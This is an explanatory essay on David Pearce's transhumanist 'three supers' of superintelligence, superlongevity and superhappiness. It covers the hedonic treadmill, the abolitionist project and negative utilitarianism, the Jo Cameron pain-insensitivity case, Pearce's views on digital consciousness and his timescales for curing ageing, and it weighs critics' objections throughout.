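# David Pearce's "three supers": superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness as transhumanist goals

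## What the three aims are and how Pearce came to transhumanism

The British philosopher David Pearce sums up transhumanism in three aims, the "three supers": superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness. He calls a future that has achieved all three a "triple S" civilisation. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Humanity+ defines transhumanism as a movement for "fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason", especially with technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Pearce co-founded Humanity+ in 1998 under an earlier name.

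Superintelligence means intelligence far above the human level in nearly every domain. Superlongevity means a lifespan without a fixed limit, which people would reach by preventing or reversing ageing. Ross (2020), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, describes the goal of the research as "physical immortality", which is a little strong because people could still die in accidents. Superhappiness means lifelong well-being far above today's human range. Ross and some other writers call it "super well-being".

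In a manifesto of July 2026, *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, Pearce presents the three aims as something transhumanists in general aspire to. He thinks the recent revolution in artificial intelligence could bring a triple S civilisation within reach later this century and beyond, although he writes that one might expect the work to take centuries or even millennia. He distinguishes early forms of each aim from mature ones but calls both "super", and he states no upper limit. He guesses that the gulf between early and mature superintelligence could be wider than the one between humans and beetles, and he thinks the same may hold for lifespan and happiness.

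### Hedonic zero, the treadmill and the set-point

Most people can roughly imagine being cleverer or living longer. Superhappiness needs more explanation because it depends on a particular way of thinking about mood.

Hedonic zero is the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experience. In *Transhumanism 2017*, an interview with Maitreya One, Pearce (2017) argues that mastery of the genome promises the means to abolish all experience below that point, from a pinprick to despair. He calls this programme the abolitionist project. Its goal differs from superhappiness, because a world in which everyone stayed just above hedonic zero would complete the project without containing any superhappiness. Pearce wants both, but gives moral priority to the abolitionist project.

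The obstacle to both is the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of mood to drift back to a personal baseline, or hedonic set-point, after good or bad events. This set-point differs from person to person. Pearce came across the idea in his youth in the writings of the psychologist Michael Eysenck, and wondered why his own set-point was so low. If the theory is right, better circumstances improve mood only temporarily. As an example, Pearce says that Indonesian peasants living in deep poverty call themselves happy at least as often as people in rich Western countries do, while hundreds of millions of affluent people are depressed. Such comparisons rely on surveys, and customs about how to answer them vary between countries, so the example illustrates the treadmill but doesn't prove it. Pearce still wants to end poverty, but he doesn't expect that to end unhappiness, because he thinks the main cause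 is genetic. He argues that in the ancestral environment, discontented people left more descendants than contented people did.

Familiar drugs such as opioids and cocaine don't solve the problem either, because they produce a brief euphoria and then trigger the same negative feedback that pulls mood back down. Intracranial self-stimulation, or "wireheading", does seem to avoid this feedback. An animal or a person delivers electrical pulses to the brain's reward centres, and Pearce notes that they develop no physiological tolerance, so the thousandth pulse is as rewarding as the first. But a creature with a constant, maximal reward has little reason to do anything else. The young Pearce was preoccupied with whether one could raise everybody's set-point without "turning us all into wirehead rats".

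His answer is what he calls gradients of bliss. Feelings would still rise and fall in response to events, but the whole range would sit above hedonic zero. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that today's experiences run from −10 to +10 and those in Pearce's future run from +20 to +30. Bad news might still lower a person from +28 to +21, and the drop would still carry information, but +21 would feel better than anything available now. Pearce insists on keeping the dips because he thinks people need them for critical insight, social responsibility and intellectual progress. Ross sums up the position as a wish to produce pleasant sensations all the time. That is correct that Pearce wants people to stay above zero, but it leaves out the variation that is supposed to distinguish his proposal from wireheading.

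### From *The Hedonistic Imperative* to the World Transhumanist Association

Pearce says he was already thinking about the elements of all three aims as a teenager. He wanted to cure ageing, read Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (the 1962 book that launched cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival), and dreamed of eternal youth, superhuman intelligence and genetically programmed well-being. He was recalling this decades later, so his account may be neater than his thinking was at the time, and he calls it idle philosophising. His main interest was already suffering, and in late 1995 he wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto that called for abolishing suffering throughout the living world and replacing it with a biology of happiness.

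Pearce did not think of the manifesto as transhumanist. Early in 1996 a transhumanist called Mitch Porter wrote to him with some kind words and told him that it was. Pearce was not wholly convinced, for political reasons. He associated the word with the American West Coast, free-market fundamentalism and the extropians, who were followers of Max More and Tom Morrow, the founders of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute a few years later. Extropian principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian term for order that emerges without planning. Pearce was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their effect on overall well-being. He thought spontaneous order in nature was a large part of what needed fixing, and he wanted what he calls "a welfare state for bunny rabbits", in which humans would take responsibility for the welfare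 of wild animals as well as their own.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosophy postgraduate at the London School of Economics, changed Pearce's mind. He contacted Pearce in 1997 with questions about the manifesto that Pearce remembers as astute, and the two went on to found the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. Bostrom's mailing-list messages from 1998 end with the address of a personal page on Pearce's website, a small sign of how closely they were working.

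Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, the message that introduced the association on 2 February, said its purpose was to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline, with a journal, conferences and public discussion of risks as well as benefits. The mission statement does not mention suffering, the central concern of Pearce's ethics. The association was still small on 10 October, when *WTA Update 2* (Bostrom, 1998), a circular that Pearce co-signed, reported 275 members, up from 120 at the end of May. The circular told members that transhumanism needed to become "utterly mainstream".

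### The clause on all sentience

Pearce's concern for animals found a place in the movement's founding statement, the Transhumanist Declaration, and the surviving drafts show roughly when. On 27 March Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, circulated a version whose seventh and last point endorsed "scientific humanism" and called transhumanism politically neutral. It did not mention well-being, human or otherwise. One reader, presumably the Tom Morrow of *Extropy*, objected that a movement that favours free research can hardly be neutral towards a party that would ban it. Three days later, in a reply headed *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, Bostrom (1998) proposed a new seventh point that addressed the objection and, without explanation, also advocated "the well-being of all sentience". In the same message he suggested calling the document a declaration. On 8 April Bostrom (1998),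 in *Transhumanist Declaration*, announced that a version was online that would "have to do for now".

Later revisions kept the commitment but changed the text around it. R. Gauthier's French translation, *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), preserves an intermediate version. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues first drafted *The Transhumanist Declaration* in 1998, and the board of Humanity+ adopted the present text in March 2009.

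| Version of point 7 | Whose well-being | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 27 March 1998 | No mention | Most transhumanists believe in individual freedom; transhumanism is neutral |
| Bostrom, 30 March 1998 | Artificial intellects, humans, non-human animals, possible extraterrestrials | Most believe in individual freedom and the free market; transhumanism is neutral and backs no party, politician or platform |
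| *Déclaration transhumaniste*, 2002 | Anything that feels, whether its brain is human, artificial, posthuman or animal | Transhumanism backs no politician, party or programme |
| Baily and colleagues, 2009 text | Humans, non-human animals, future artificial intellects, modified life forms and other intelligences that technology may produce | No mention |

Somewhat ironically, the edit in the second row that added animals to the text also added the free market, one of the associations that had put Pearce off the label. The free market was gone from this point of the text by 2002. Extraterrestrials are no longer mentioned either, although "all sentience" would still cover them, since the 2009 list only gives examples.

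It is hard to say how much of this was Pearce's doing. Bostrom had thanked him, along with a dozen others, for comments on the draft of 27 March, and the clause is closer to *The Hedonistic Imperative* than to anything in extropian writing of the time. It is reasonable to guess that Pearce influenced it, but there is no record of this in the messages, and Pearce cites the clause with approval but doesn't claim to have written it.

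The clause is also weaker than Pearce's own position. Advocating the well-being of all sentient beings is compatible with leaving much suffering in place, and many people who would endorse the clause would refuse to redesign predators such as wolves. The Declaration's first point is closer to the abolitionist project. The 2009 text lists ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth as things humanity might overcome. The March 1998 draft listed "suffering" without the word "involuntary". The added adjective leaves room for people who choose hardship, and Pearce makes the same allowance when he describes his goal as an end to involuntary unpleasant experience.

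The first three items on that list, stated positively, are close to the three supers, but overcoming cognitive shortcomings could stop well short of superintelligence, and someone free of involuntary suffering need not be especially happy. The fourth item, space, has no counterpart in Pearce's trio. The Declaration also does not rank its aims as he does. Its fifth point lists the relief of "grave suffering" among several urgent priorities, alongside preserving life and reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential).

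### Separate causes and older words

Early transhumanists tended to work from longer lists. Bostrom's introductory essay *What is Transhumanism?* (1998, lightly revised in 2001) discussed ten prospects. Superintelligent machines came first, lifelong emotional well-being second and vastly extended lifespans sixth. The others included space colonies, molecular nanotechnology, the uploading of minds to computers and the extinction of intelligent life. Bostrom mentioned Pearce only under well-being. He thought the prospects had feasibility in common, and his "Technology Postulate" was the hypothesis that several of these changes, or others just as profound, would become possible within about seventy years. Reducing such a list to three goals means choosing what matters. Space travel and nanotechnology drop out, presumably because they are means, or because a longer, wiser and happier life doesn't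 obviously require them.

The remaining three had mostly separate champions. Ross considers Aubrey de Grey the most prominent advocate of superlongevity. De Grey's SENS Research Foundation (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence) treats ageing as accumulated damage and seeks to restore the body's molecules, cells and tissues to their state before degeneration. Others share his goal but dispute his method. The biologist Michael Rose distrusts de Grey's reliance on speculative technology and prefers tissue-level repair, while the nanotechnologists Robert Freitas and Eric Drexler imagine tiny machines that would repair the body from inside.

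The best-known figure in superintelligence is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a "Singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond prediction. Ross distinguishes three routes to superintelligence, which are building an artificial intelligence, copying a human brain into software, and connecting living brains to computers. Kurzweil's interest in the second route also makes him an advocate of superlongevity, since a mind that runs as software need not die with its body. De Grey's version of superlongevity instead keeps the body and renews it indefinitely. Pearce doubts that a mind copied into software would be alive at all, because he thinks digital computers cannot be conscious.

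Bostrom and Ross both associate well-being with Pearce, and Ross names no one else in that role. Other transhumanists also valued happiness. Humanity+ says that many of them want to become beings with a greater capacity for pleasure, love and serenity, freedom from ageing, and an intellect as far above human genius as humans are above other primates. Pearce built a whole programme on pleasure, which is only one of the many items in the Humanity+ account.

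The term "superintelligence" arose independently of the trio. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and in a 1998 introductory essay Bostrom defined superintelligence as artificial intelligence that outclasses the best human brains in practically every discipline, including social skills. His 2014 definition, which Ross quotes, covers "any intellect" that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The change matters for Pearce because he expects superintelligence to come from enhanced biological minds, which the 1998 definition excluded.

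The origin of "superlongevity" is obscure, and there is no good reason to credit Pearce with it. Ross says that Pearce coined "abolitionism" as the name for phasing out unpleasant experience, but only that he "promotes" the three supers as a way of understanding transhumanism.

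## Why Pearce puts the end of suffering first

Pearce thinks a civilisation with superintelligence and superlongevity could still be miserable. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), he argued that eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superhuman intelligence would probably leave people feeling, on average, no better than hunter-gatherers did, unless they also changed the brain's reward system.

Pearce bases the abolitionist project on the claims that suffering has overriding moral weight and that its causes are largely biological. He argues that better circumstances cannot remove those causes because of the hedonic treadmill, so anyone who wants to end suffering has to change the biology.

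### From moral weight to biology

Pearce bases the moral weight of suffering on what intense pain is like. Severe pain overrides every other project while it lasts, so someone who has just caught a hand in a door has no patience for being reminded of the finer things in life. He also argues that because physics does not single out any person, place or time as special, a stranger's agony deserves the same urgency as one's own.

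This is persuasive for agony, but less so for mild discomfort, which doesn't outweigh many other concerns. Impartiality also doesn't make relieving pain more important than creating pleasure, since a stranger's joy is as real as one's own. Pearce defends that priority with an asymmetry. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread on The Philosophy Forum, he said that the badness of suffering is evident to whoever feels it, whereas there is nothing inherently wrong with not existing. He also said there that he would refuse to harm a single child in return for millions of years of indescribable happiness. People who think that a good life easily makes up for its headaches will not find the asymmetry obvious.

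People can support abolishing suffering without agreeing that it comes first. Pearce argues that classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering on the same scale, should see the project as "Bentham plus biotechnology". He thinks Buddhists should welcome it if it works, and that believers in an infinitely merciful God should not assume God wants less for living things than humans can imagine. Pearce also thinks the duty to end suffering is fairly new. As he told FARSIGHT, nobody could sensibly call suffering immoral while nobody could do anything about it.

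In the abstract of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce extends his evolutionary account of discontent to pain. Twin studies suggest that genes account for part of the difference between people's set-points. Pearce also argues that circumstances matter less than people expect. He says that suicide rates usually fall in wartime, and that people who lose the use of their limbs in an accident are typically no more unhappy six months later than before.

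Pearce's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. A trait can be partly heritable and still respond to circumstances. Height is strongly heritable, but better nutrition has made whole populations taller. Pearce concedes that circumstances can lower a set-point if they cause prolonged, uncontrollable stress. He also concedes that his comparison with hunter-gatherers is hard to prove without better brain scans. He supports social reform, including a basic income, free healthcare and guaranteed housing, but argues that it cannot end suffering on its own. That is more plausible than the claim that reform makes no lasting difference to how people feel.

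### Whether his ethics supports superhappiness

Negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering has moral priority over increasing happiness, clearly supports the abolitionist project. But Pearce's strict version gives happiness no weight of its own, so it is hard to justify the goal of superhappiness on that basis.

In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, an essay he signed with his initials in 2005, Pearce accepted that negative utilitarianism does not require people to keep amplifying pleasure, and that a negative utilitarian would have no duties left once suffering had ended. On the forum, he said that superhappiness is not morally urgent.

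A negative utilitarian still has two indirect reasons to promote superhappiness. First, very few people are negative utilitarians, so Pearce thinks a campaign for positive goals is more likely to succeed than one under that label. Second, if people would be sad to lose the prospect of a blissful future, a negative utilitarian has to count that sadness as suffering. Neither reason would apply once nobody's wellbeing could fall below zero. Moving everyone from +5 to +80 would then be pleasant but morally optional, so Pearce's enthusiasm for superhappiness seems to come from somewhere other than his ethical theory.

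Classical utilitarianism supports superhappiness much more strongly than negative utilitarianism does. In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Pearce argues that classical utilitarians must accept what he calls paradise-engineering. He thinks they would even have to convert the accessible universe into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which would destroy a triple S civilisation. Negative utilitarians could leave such a civilisation alone, although critics usually say their view requires destroying the world.

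### The button and the law

That accusation is nearly as old as the theory's name. Karl Popper had proposed minimising avoidable suffering as one of three principles for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. As Toby Ord recounts in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, R. N. Smart replied by naming the principle "negative utilitarianism" and pointing out that a consistent negative utilitarian should support destroying the world, even violently, because that would cause less suffering than letting ordinary life continue. Most people think destroying the world would be monstrous and conclude that the theory is wrong.

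In his 2026 manifesto, Pearce calls himself a "button-pressing negative utilitarian", referring to a thought experiment about a button that would instantly and painlessly end all sentient life. In his 2005 essay, he explains that he would accept this outcome because a negative utilitarian would have no grounds for objecting if the end really were painless. But he argues that no such button exists. Planning the end of life would cause distress, the plan would fail, and people who love life would go on having children regardless. The practical course is therefore to reduce suffering by means that other people can accept.

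This is also why he wants the law to uphold the sanctity of human and animal life. He told the forum that he regards this sanctity as a fiction, but that abandoning it would most likely lead to worse consequences. For the same reason, he thinks negative utilitarians should support a law that forbids doctors to kill patients in chronic pain without their prior consent.

The reply is sound as a guide to conduct, but it does not answer Smart's objection, which is about whether pressing the button would be right, and Pearce thinks it would be. His support for the law also rests on predictions about consequences, so it would end if those predictions changed. Someone who thinks killing is wrong because of what it does to the people killed will want a firmer reason.

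Other theories face similar objections. Pearce imagines a world in which pleasure and pain balance exactly, so that one more pinprick would oblige a classical utilitarian to favour destroying it. The philosopher Simon Knutsson argues that comparable objections to other forms of consequentialism are at least as persuasive, so the world-destruction argument is no reason to prefer those theories to negative utilitarianism. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on needs rather than pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

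### Electrodes, drugs and genes

Pearce considers three ways of changing the biology, which he lists from least to most socially plausible. He presents them as alternatives that people could also combine, though Ross describes them as steps in a single process.

Wireheading, the stimulation of the brain's reward centres with electrodes, would remove most motives, including the motive to raise children. Pearce says wireheads "don't want to raise baby wireheads", so a population that adopted the method would die out or shrink relative to people who refused it. He thinks it would be imprudent to aim for uniform bliss now, but he does not rule it out in the far future if machines could take over everything unpleasant or routine.

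Better drugs appeal to him more. He imagines one that would raise the set-point and that people would use as smokers use nicotine, settling at a preferred level rather than continually raising the dose. But he objects that everyone would need it from birth and for life. In Brightly Magazine's *Transhumanism and the End of Suffering* (2022), he calls drugs "just a stopgap", though elsewhere he expects people to keep using them for fine, reversible control of their moods.

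Genetic change would make a high hedonic set-point part of a person's normal constitution. Pearce's model is hyperthymia, a temperament that is unusually happy without being manic. Hyperthymic people still have better and worse days, and he says they tend to be energetic and productive. He cites the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who describes himself as having "a ridiculously high hedonic set-point". Pearce would start with embryo screening and go on to gene editing, perhaps eventually adding extra copies of genes that promote hyperthymia. People's moods would still return to a baseline, but a much higher one. Their tastes could stay the same, so someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still do so.

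Pearce thinks most parents who could choose a child's set-point would choose a high one without needing a philosophical argument, partly because happy children are more fun to raise. He admits that this is not rigorous, and that radical life extension might force societies to restrict reproduction. He says nobody will force critics to be cheerful, but an embryo cannot consent to a high set-point or a low one. He suspects people may eventually regard unedited conception as child abuse, and he asks whether the law should still allow it. A ban would make the programme much less voluntary for parents.

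The same programme covers animals, since Pearce thinks a pig can suffer as much as a toddler. He wants humans first to stop farming and killing animals, with the help of cultured meat, and then to reform life in the wild. Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population faster than ordinary inheritance, could reduce animals' suffering and turn predators into herbivores. Fertility control would replace starvation as the limit on their numbers. Pearce thinks even weak benevolence would be enough if helping animals cost people almost nothing. He says most shoppers will pay a penny extra for free-range eggs, but sales fall sharply when the difference is 20 pence. He recommends pilot studies in sealed artificial biospheres, which is sensible because a gene drive could also spread a mistake.

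### How a fall from +100 to +70 could warn of harm

Pearce's own scale for gradients of bliss also puts today's range at −10 to +10, but it puts the future range at +70 to +100. He says these numbers are not a prediction. He sometimes picks a wide future range, here thirty points compared with today's twenty, to answer critics who expect paradise to be monotonous.

Suppose a woman touches a hot stove. Today she might drop from +2 to −8, pull her hand away and be more careful afterwards. In Pearce's future she would drop from +100 to +70, pull her hand away, and return to +100 once it had healed. A lesser problem, such as a draught, might take her only to +95, so she could still judge how serious a problem was by the size of the drop.

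The example works only if the brain can respond to the change and ignore the absolute level. Pearce points out that some people with chronic depression live almost entirely below zero and still respond to things getting better or worse. He argues that if one mind can run on gradients of misery, another could run on gradients of bliss. He also notes that a robot can avoid acid without feeling anything. This shows that some systems can avoid harm without pain, but not that a human brain could.

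### The case of Jo Cameron

One of Pearce's examples is Jo Cameron, who feels little pain or anxiety. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she had a hand operation in Inverness that is normally painful, but she rated her pain afterwards at 0 out of 10 and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced a badly degenerated hip that she said had never hurt. She scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and 0 out of 29 on one for depression, and reported never panicking, even in a recent road accident. The doctors described her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

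Her DNA had an unusual combination of two features. One was a common variant of *FAAH*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. The other was a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters nearby, which removed the start of a previously unknown gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the blood of four unrelated controls, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son had the deletion without the variant and was partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lacked the deletion and felt pain normally.

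Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) investigated how the deletion works in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*. They cut the same stretch of DNA out of one chromosome in human kidney cells, and *FAAH* activity fell by about half. They found that *FAAH-OUT* normally helps keep the neighbouring *FAAH* gene switched on, and that the deleted stretch also contains a sequence that boosts it. This makes it much more credible that the deletion affects the enzyme, although experiments in kidney cells cannot show how it affects mood.

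The case supports Pearce on an important point, because it shows that a person can apparently live for decades with very little pain or anxiety, raise a family and stay active. But she is only one person, and the questionnaires measured symptoms of anxiety and depression, so a score of zero doesn't show how far above hedonic zero she lives. She also reported long-standing memory lapses. The most serious problem for the stove example is that Pearce wants to replace pain with another warning signal, while she often had no warning of a burn until she smelled her own flesh.

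Turning the discovery into a treatment has also been difficult. Mikaeili and colleagues note that drug developers have worked on *FAAH* inhibitors for about twenty years without getting one into clinical use. One trial ended in a death, which researchers later traced to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

### Whether people need suffering

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose objections Ross sets out, argues that sympathy, compassion, courage and great art all come from confronting suffering. He also fears that governments could use mood control to pacify people, as the rulers of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* do with the drug soma. Pearce replies that low mood more often produces helplessness than character, while higher mood makes people more resilient. He thinks biotechnology could strengthen empathy directly, and that his gradients differ from soma's shallow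 contentment because people would keep their critical judgement. This is a good answer about resilience but a less reassuring one about governments, since whoever controlled the technology could presumably set the gradients so that obedience felt best.

In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020), the psychologist Brock Bastian agrees with Pearce that the answer is yes, but doubts that suffering can be abolished. He argues that a fall in pleasure makes people less keen to pursue a reward, whereas sudden pain makes them flee a threat. He adds that in a world without pain, low levels of bliss might come to feel quite uncomfortable. This is the hardest problem for Pearce's scale, because a drop to +70 may have to feel awful to make someone snatch a hand off a stove, and then it is unclear why it should count as +70.

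Pearce argues that hedonic zero is an objective feature of experience and that happiness, unlike income, is not relative. A 25% pay rise can disappoint someone whose colleagues got 50%, but he thinks a better reward system would feel better regardless of what other people had. People with lifelong depression suffer without having known happiness, so he sees no reason why happy people should need to have known misery. He also cites research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge that separates "wanting" from "liking" in the brain. In principle, then, an urge to act could be strong while the accompanying feeling stayed pleasant, though it is an open question whether this could work for a burn.

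Bastian (2018), in *The Other Side of Happiness*, also argues that pain and pleasure are physically linked, so that numbing one numbs the other. He describes an experiment in which 167 students took either paracetamol or a placebo and then rated forty pictures. Those who took paracetamol reacted less strongly to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. This is a reason to be cautious about drugs that blunt emotion in general, but it does not show that every way of reducing pain also reduces pleasure. Cameron's reported cheerfulness is some evidence that pain can be reduced without this effect.

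Riggio (2015), in *A Transhuman Remains All Too Human*, objects that people improve themselves because their limitations hurt. According to Ross, Riggio thinks that people who felt good whatever they did would have no reason to change and could remain "the same old jerk". Pearce replies that he always loses to his computer at chess, but he keeps trying to win and doesn't suffer. He also says that the happiest people tend to have the most desires. These replies address ambition better than bad character. Pearce presents a higher set-point as compatible with people's existing values, so a cruel person could become happier and stay cruel. He would prefer to re-engineer cruel preferences too, and says that people could keep a painless equivalent of guilt, but he treats changing people's preferences as optional.

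Ross traces Riggio's argument to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Nozick thought that many people would refuse to plug in, and inferred that something besides pleasure matters to them. Pearce's closest reply is that the hedonic treadmill would operate in virtual worlds too, and that people should not retreat into them while animals are still suffering in nature. This doesn't fully answer Nozick, because his machine could presumably bypass the treadmill. A better defence is that gradients of bliss would leave people in the real world, with real friends. The objection has more force against the uniform bliss that Pearce allows for the far future, when machines would do everything else.

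## How the other two aims fit, and where the three conflict

Superhappiness matters most to Pearce, but he doesn't necessarily think people should work on it first. In remarks published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in *What is Transhumanism? – the 3 Supers* (2014), he said that superhappiness and superlongevity "might not best yield to direct attack", and that superintelligence could potentially deliver both.

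Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that greater intelligence should eventually bring greater happiness, because happiness is usually one of people's goals and more intelligent beings pursue their goals more effectively. He acknowledges that people who want to be happy don't necessarily want everyone to be happy, and gives Genghis Khan as an example. Whether superintelligence would bring happiness to everyone therefore depends on what kind of superintelligence develops.

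By 2026 the practical order was less clear. In the manifesto, Pearce implies that he has a "detailed genetic blueprint" for superhappiness but says he has none for ageing. Parents could start raising their children's hedonic set-points through embryo screening long before anyone is superintelligent, while superlongevity would probably have to wait for help from AI. But "blueprint" overstates the progress on superhappiness, since drug developers have not yet turned even Jo Cameron's mutation into a treatment.

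### Full-spectrum superintelligence

Most definitions of superintelligence are about performance. Pearce's wider notion, full-spectrum superintelligence, also covers conscious experience. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, sums it up as "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist known for making and trying new psychedelic drugs. The 2012 chapter has a longer list, which he calls provisional, of what such a mind would need:

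1. phenomenal binding, the joining of separate sensations into one unified experience
2. a self, or something equivalent, that the intelligence belongs to
3. the ability to understand other minds from their own point of view
4. a way of telling what is important from what is trivial
5. the ability to reason in many kinds of conscious state, including dreams, psychedelic states and states that nobody has yet had
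6. the mathematical, linguistic and pattern-matching skill that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thought faster computers would clearly improve only the sixth. The third is his answer to the problem of Genghis Khan. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, which is uncommon, may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. Pearce imagines that a superintelligence with a much more general version of this ability could not wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel their pain as its own. Empathy alone doesn't guarantee this, because someone who feels a stranger's pain could also stop feeling it by looking away. Pearce accepts that people with the condition can fail to act for everyone's good, but he attributes this to cognitive limits that a full-spectrum mind wouldn't have.

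### Editing genes with the help of AI

Pearce expects these minds to develop from human ones. People would simulate and refine edits to their genomes on a computer before changing their own cells. If an edit made them cleverer, they could design better edits and software for the next round. Adults could do this within their own lifetimes, whereas he thinks changes made only through embryos would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Implanted chips would supply whatever digital computers do well, so in the manifesto Pearce expects "neurochipped" people to be able to do everything that AI can do, "and vastly more".

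Pearce's own example shows how hard this could be. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the edit might try to compensate with a variant of another gene, *SCN9A*, that raises the pain threshold, but that edit could have side effects too. Pearce admits such complications "soon snowball". He expects accidents and says proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades.

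*Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues), the volume that contains the chapter, includes a sceptical reply by the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh. He objects that the feedback loop needs a computer that can simulate a whole person accurately enough to show what an edit would do, which would take a breakthrough in computing. He also recalls that roboticists in the 1980s tried to build intelligence in layers, but each new layer of behaviour disrupted those below it, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. He suspects that people editing genes would likewise end up spending their time undoing mistakes.

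AI has improved enormously since 2012, which makes the first objection less daunting. But better software can't easily replace data on what an edit does over eighty years, because someone has to live with the edit that long before the data exists. So the loop probably has at least one slow step, however fast the AI becomes. Nourbakhsh also jokes that people who controlled their own moods could make themselves perfectly happy with a botched upgrade. Gradients of bliss might still let them notice the fault, if they hadn't altered their own warning signals.

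### Whether digital computers can be conscious

Pearce thinks a digital computer could never be a full-spectrum superintelligence because it would lack phenomenal binding. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of brain cells respond to its colour, edges and motion, yet the person sees a single moving ball. Some brain injuries partly undo this binding. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion.

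Pearce infers that binding is extremely useful, and argues that classical physics cannot explain it. The 1.3 billion people in China would not become one conscious mind however many connections there were between them, and he doesn't see how billions of separate neurons could either. He conjectures that binding depends on quantum coherence, in which parts of a system share a single physical state. Ordinary digital computers don't work this way, so he thinks they are "zombies" that process information without feeling anything.

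Pearce acknowledges that this is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that coherence of this kind in the brain would last no more than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which seems far too short to be useful for thinking. Pearce accepts that each state would be very brief, and suggests that the brain runs through them in extremely rapid succession.

The main reply comes from functionalists, who think a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. They would expect a patient to stay conscious if surgeons replaced every neuron with a chip that did exactly what the neuron did. On this view, binding would mean using information about colour, shape and motion together, which a computer could do. Ray Kurzweil similarly thinks understanding emerges from complex patterns of activity in the brain and could emerge from the same patterns in a machine. Ross objects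 that calling understanding "emergent" doesn't explain how it arises.

That is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but Pearce's own argument has a similar gap. He argues that functionalists assume which properties of a neuron matter, but he cannot show that quantum coherence matters. He also admits that nobody knows how brains solve the binding problem. The injuries he cites fit an ordinary neural explanation at least as well, since damage to the brain's wiring could disrupt binding whether or not coherence was involved. In the 2014 remarks he allowed that he could be "hopelessly wrong" about digital sentience, which seems to fit the evidence better than his more confident statements.

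Recent progress in AI makes some of Pearce's claims about the limits of computers look much too strong. In 2012 he wrote that navigating a hostile environment would leave the fastest classical supercomputer "grinding away until Doomsday". He also doubted that computers could understand people's intentions, which he considered essential to human language. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through busy cities, and language models can discuss people's motives at length. He did advise readers at the time to stay agnostic about whether robots would eventually match such abilities. AI's success in mathematics doesn't count against him, because it belongs to the sixth item on his list. By 2026 he was writing that the upper limits of insentient AI are unknown and will probably astonish people.

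These achievements don't show whether computers are conscious. A system might talk fluently about pain without feeling any, and Pearce would call it a very capable zombie. By that reasoning, though, a machine's poor performance is only weak evidence that it isn't conscious. Pearce relied on such evidence in 2012, when he contrasted a clumsy four-legged robot with a bumblebee, and that kind of argument no longer helps him much.

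### Ageing, timescales and cryonics

Pearce says much less about how to achieve superlongevity. In the 2017 interview, he estimated that a full cure for ageing would take "hundreds of years", although he thought the first "quasi-immortal" humans might already have been born. Both could be true if early treatments keep some people alive long enough to receive better ones. He expected people to have stopped growing old by the 23rd century, and perhaps by the 22nd.

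One obstacle he mentioned is that some genes may help people when they are young but harm them later, so removing the harm could also remove the benefit. The other is that surgeons can't replace a patient's brain as they can a heart or a kidney, because the result would be a different person.

Pearce's timescale for superlongevity has shortened less since 2017 than the manifesto's "later this century and beyond" suggests. The late 21st century is not far from the optimistic end of his 2017 range, and "and beyond" sets no deadline. He now calls AI a "game-changer" for ageing, but he is describing what it could do in principle. He also writes that the path to superlongevity is uncertain and that he is still pessimistic about timescales. His stated worry is war between countries with weapons of mass destruction, so he may now be more hopeful about the science than about the politics.

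Pearce has few doubts that ageing is worth curing, and he compares it to progeria, a rare disorder that causes people to die in their teens from diseases of old age. Nobody celebrates progeria, and he thinks ageless people will find it just as absurd that their ancestors defended ordinary ageing. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks ageing is acceptable because it is normal, but it doesn't address practical worries, such as whether a society without ageing would have room for many children.

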